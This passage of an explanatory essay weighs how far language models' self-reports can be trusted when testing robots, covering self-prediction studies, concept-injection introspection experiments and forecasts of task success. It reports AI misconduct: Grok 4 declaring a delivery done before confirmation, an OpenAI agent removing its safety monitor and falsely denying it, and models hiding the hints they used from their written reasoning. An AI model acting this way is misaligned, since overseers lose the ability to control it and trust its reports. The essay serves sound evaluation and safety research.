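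| Whether a hint or a challenge would sway Llama 70B | 74.5% correct | 76.5% correct |

In a further test, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, using no questions about GPT-4o itself. Its predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so they had partly shifted to reflect the change.

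Binder and colleagues suggest that the model works out its answer internally and then identifies the property it was asked about. That would explain why the ability failed for long answers, such as the name of the main character in a story the model would write. The last row of the table shows a more serious limit, because a tester would want to know whether a robot's language model gives in to pressure. Before the special training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer, so an ordinary model's statements about itself would not have been much use even on these questions.

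Critics have also questioned whether the advantage shows privileged access. Models tend to predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, so a model might predict itself best only because it is most similar to itself. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this similarity with 21 open models. They asked each model which sentences were grammatical or which word was likely to come next, then compared its answers with the probabilities it assigned to the text. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a nearly identical model.

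The results from 2026 still conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanation of its own answer helps others predict its behaviour more than an explanation by a different model that gave the same answer, even a stronger one. This held for every model family in the study. But in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two small models trained on data about their own behaviour predicted it no better than a different model trained on the same data. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found no statistically detectable advantage for leading models over small ones in describing their own tendencies accurately. The leading models' predictions about themselves also fitted smaller models about equally well. They seem to have become better at predicting AI assistants in general. So a robot that correctly says it sometimes loses track of hidden objects may be repeating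 something true of most robots.

### Inserting a concept and asking about it

Lindsey's 2025 experiments at Anthropic tested something closer to looking inward. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded a model's activations when he asked it about a word, such as "dust", and subtracted the average for other words, which left a pattern that roughly stands for the concept. He then added this pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, because otherwise it could have noticed the word in its own output.

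At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. That is impressive given that it had no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, and that the same injections did not make it answer yes to unrelated questions. In one failed trial, with "ocean" injected, it denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and warns that the descriptions the model gives with a correct answer may be invented.

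Another of his experiments shows how such inventions can arise. He forced the model to answer a question with an irrelevant word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally it answered that the word was an accident. But if he had injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations, it tended to say the word was intentional and make up a reason for it. Something similar could happen in a robot whose language model has to explain a movement that another program chose.

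Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection test on two large open models with 821 concepts. Among coherent answers, Qwen detected up to 54% of injections and Llama up to 32%, again with no false alarms. But neither named the right concept more than about 14% of the time, and 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but not identify what it is.

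They also asked control questions, and at some settings the models answered yes about as often when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked about themselves. Even at a setting where the main result held up, Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials. A robot's builder could easily mistake such a report for evidence that the robot senses its own body.

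*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) is the main challenge to the positive interpretation. It added trials that left the model's activations unaltered but used a prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept. A model that monitors its own activations should distinguish these trials from real injections, but two open models that had reproduced Lindsey's pattern often labelled the prompt-only trials as injections. When given "the prompt was manipulated" as a third possible answer, Llama 3.1 70B performed near chance, and Qwen3 32B mostly answered that nothing had happened.

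Singh and colleagues think the models may only be detecting that something is unusual. They compare this with a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number gets too large. The rule would be accurate, but nobody would say it was examining its own thoughts. They do not claim that models lack introspection, and they could not run their test on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

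Other work suggests that models can detect more than they report. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes a study that traced detection in one open model to a particular circuit. By default, part of the circuit produces the answer "no", and signs of an injection suppress it. *Latent Introspection* also reports that changing the prompt affected detection fairly little in two open models but a great deal in a third, Qwen-32B. A test with a single prompt can therefore misrepresent how much a model can detect. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence on privileged access mixed, which seems right.

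### Forecasts of success

A robot's most useful self-report is a forecast of whether it can do a task. Early evidence suggests that models can make such forecasts. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), from Anthropic, found that models could learn to estimate whether they knew the answer to a question, though their estimates were less reliable on new kinds of task.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks, then had them try. Two measures are relevant here. Overconfidence is the average forecast minus the actual success rate:

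$$\text{Overconfidence} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{p}_i - \frac{\text{number of successes}}{N}$$

where $\hat{p}_i$ is the forecast for task *i* and *N* is the number of tasks. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half, so forecasts made at random score 0.5. An invented example with two robots shows the difference:

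| Task | Robot A's forecast | Robot B's forecast | Result for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cup | 90% | 95% | Success |
| Look where a person is looking | 90% | 95% | Success |
| Find a hidden toy | 90% | 80% | Failure |
| Open a jar | 90% | 70% | Failure |
| **Overconfidence** | **40 points** | **35 points** | |
| **Discrimination** | **0.5** | **1.0** | |

Both robots are badly overconfident, but B's forecasts tell a tester which tasks to worry about, while A's tell the tester nothing.

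All the models that Barkan and colleagues tested were overconfident, and most did better than chance at discrimination. Newer and larger models were generally no better, except among the Claude models, which improved from one version to the next.

The researchers then offered each model a series of nine paid contracts. The model earned $1 for solving a task and lost $1 for failing, and it could turn any contract down. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could solve about half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious without getting better at telling which tasks it could solve. GPT-4.1 barely changed and roughly broke even. Every model kept predicting success more than half the time, on average, even though the conversation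 included its record of failures.

On longer programming jobs, with up to 70 steps, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident in their forecasts as they worked. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at distinguishing success from failure at the end than after the first step.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the tasks were in software. Forecasts for a robot could be worse, since the outcome also depends on a gripper and a controller that the language model may have little information about. Still, a tester can score this kind of self-report, and most models beat chance, which counts in its favour.

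### Accounts of what it has just done

Reports about past actions are not reliable either. In one Butter-Bench run, Grok 4 sent the message "Butter delivered at your location!" and left for its dock six seconds later, before anyone could confirm taking the butter. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports a more serious case, in which a software agent at OpenAI removed a safety monitor in October and then "falsely claimed to the user that it had not". OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation for the agent's behaviour.

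It isn't clear whether that denial was closer to a lie or to a mistake. Either way, someone testing a robot should take the result of each trial from the video and the record of commands instead of asking the robot how it went.

The text that many models write while working out an answer cannot replace such a record. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers planted hints in a question. The models used the hints to reach their answers but mentioned them in their written reasoning less than half the time.

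### When a self-report would count for more

A robot's statement about itself can still be evidence. As with a chatbot's verdict, its likelihood ratio depends on how often the robot would make the statement if it were false. A tester can look for three things that would make this kind of false statement less likely.

**The description predicts something checkable.** "I can find a toy under one of two cloths after 10 seconds, but not after a minute" is more useful than "I understand objects" because it makes a specific prediction, which a tester can check within an afternoon by trying both delays. The trials are then the main evidence. But if the robot has correctly predicted its performance on 50 varied tasks, its prediction for a similar, untested task deserves some weight.

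**It stays stable under rewording.** The tester should ask the question neutrally, then in a form that invites a yes and in one that invites a no. The tester should also vary the system prompt, for example by describing the robot as a baby and then as a household appliance. If the robot claims to understand the world under the first description and denies it under the second, the claim comes from the prompt. Stability alone isn't enough, since a model can repeat a memorised sentence however the question is worded.

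The robot's description of itself should come from a system that nobody trained to give that description, so the builder should disclose the system prompt and any training on how the robot talks about itself. This condition is the hardest to meet, because ordinary training text contains so many claims to have a mind. It also applies to denials. Lindsey found that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and that versions trained to avoid refusing did better, so a modest answer may also be a product of training.

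A simple control is to connect the same language model to an arm that only replays a fixed script, with the same prompt and the same kind of status messages. Suppose the claim to learn like a child appears in 90% of conversations with the real robot and 88% with the scripted arm. The claim then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.02, so it is almost worthless as evidence.

Lindsey also requires a self-report to be grounded, meaning that it would change if the state it describes were different. On a robot, a tester can check this by switching off the memory that stores where the toy went. If the robot still says it remembers, its report did not depend on that memory. If it says something is wrong, the tester should also switch off an unrelated part, such as the microphone. A robot that gives the same answer both times may only be detecting that something is unusual, as Singh and colleagues suspect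 the language models do.

### Training models to report accurately

Some researchers think self-reports are poor mainly because nobody has trained models to make good ones. The philosopher Robert Long proposed such training in 2023. Binder and colleagues, including Long, hope people will eventually be able to ask a model about its beliefs and goals and get answers that its training data did not determine.

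Researchers have made some progress. Singh and colleagues mention that Rivera and Africa trained models specifically for the injection test, and *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that models can learn to report injections of concepts not included in their training. Lindsey describes a study by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues, who trained two OpenAI models to make choices using randomly generated weights, such as how much one feature of an option should matter compared with another. The models could then state the weights fairly accurately without seeing their own choices. Further training made their reports more accurate.

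Critics reply that this kind of training may create a new skill instead of revealing an existing one. Singh and colleagues left specially trained models out of their study because the training may give a model a mechanism for that one task. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* raises a related problem with a common control, in which researchers compare an injected concept with a random disturbance of the same size. The two may disrupt the model to different degrees, so the model could be detecting the disruption instead of the concept. The training that Binder and colleagues used also did not consistently improve performance on other tests of self-knowledge.

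Much of this dispute doesn't matter for testing a robot. A forecast that is right nine times out of ten is useful whether it comes from introspection or from a learned summary of past results. It does matter whether accuracy on one kind of self-report carries over to another, because a robot that reports accurately on injected words may still be wrong about whether it can find a toy.

The training also needs correct answers. Rivera and Africa knew which concept they had injected, and Plunkett's team knew the weights. Nobody has a comparable answer for "I have the general intelligence of a 12-month-old" until someone has tested the robot against infants. A robot trained to say it before then would only be repeating its builder's opinion.
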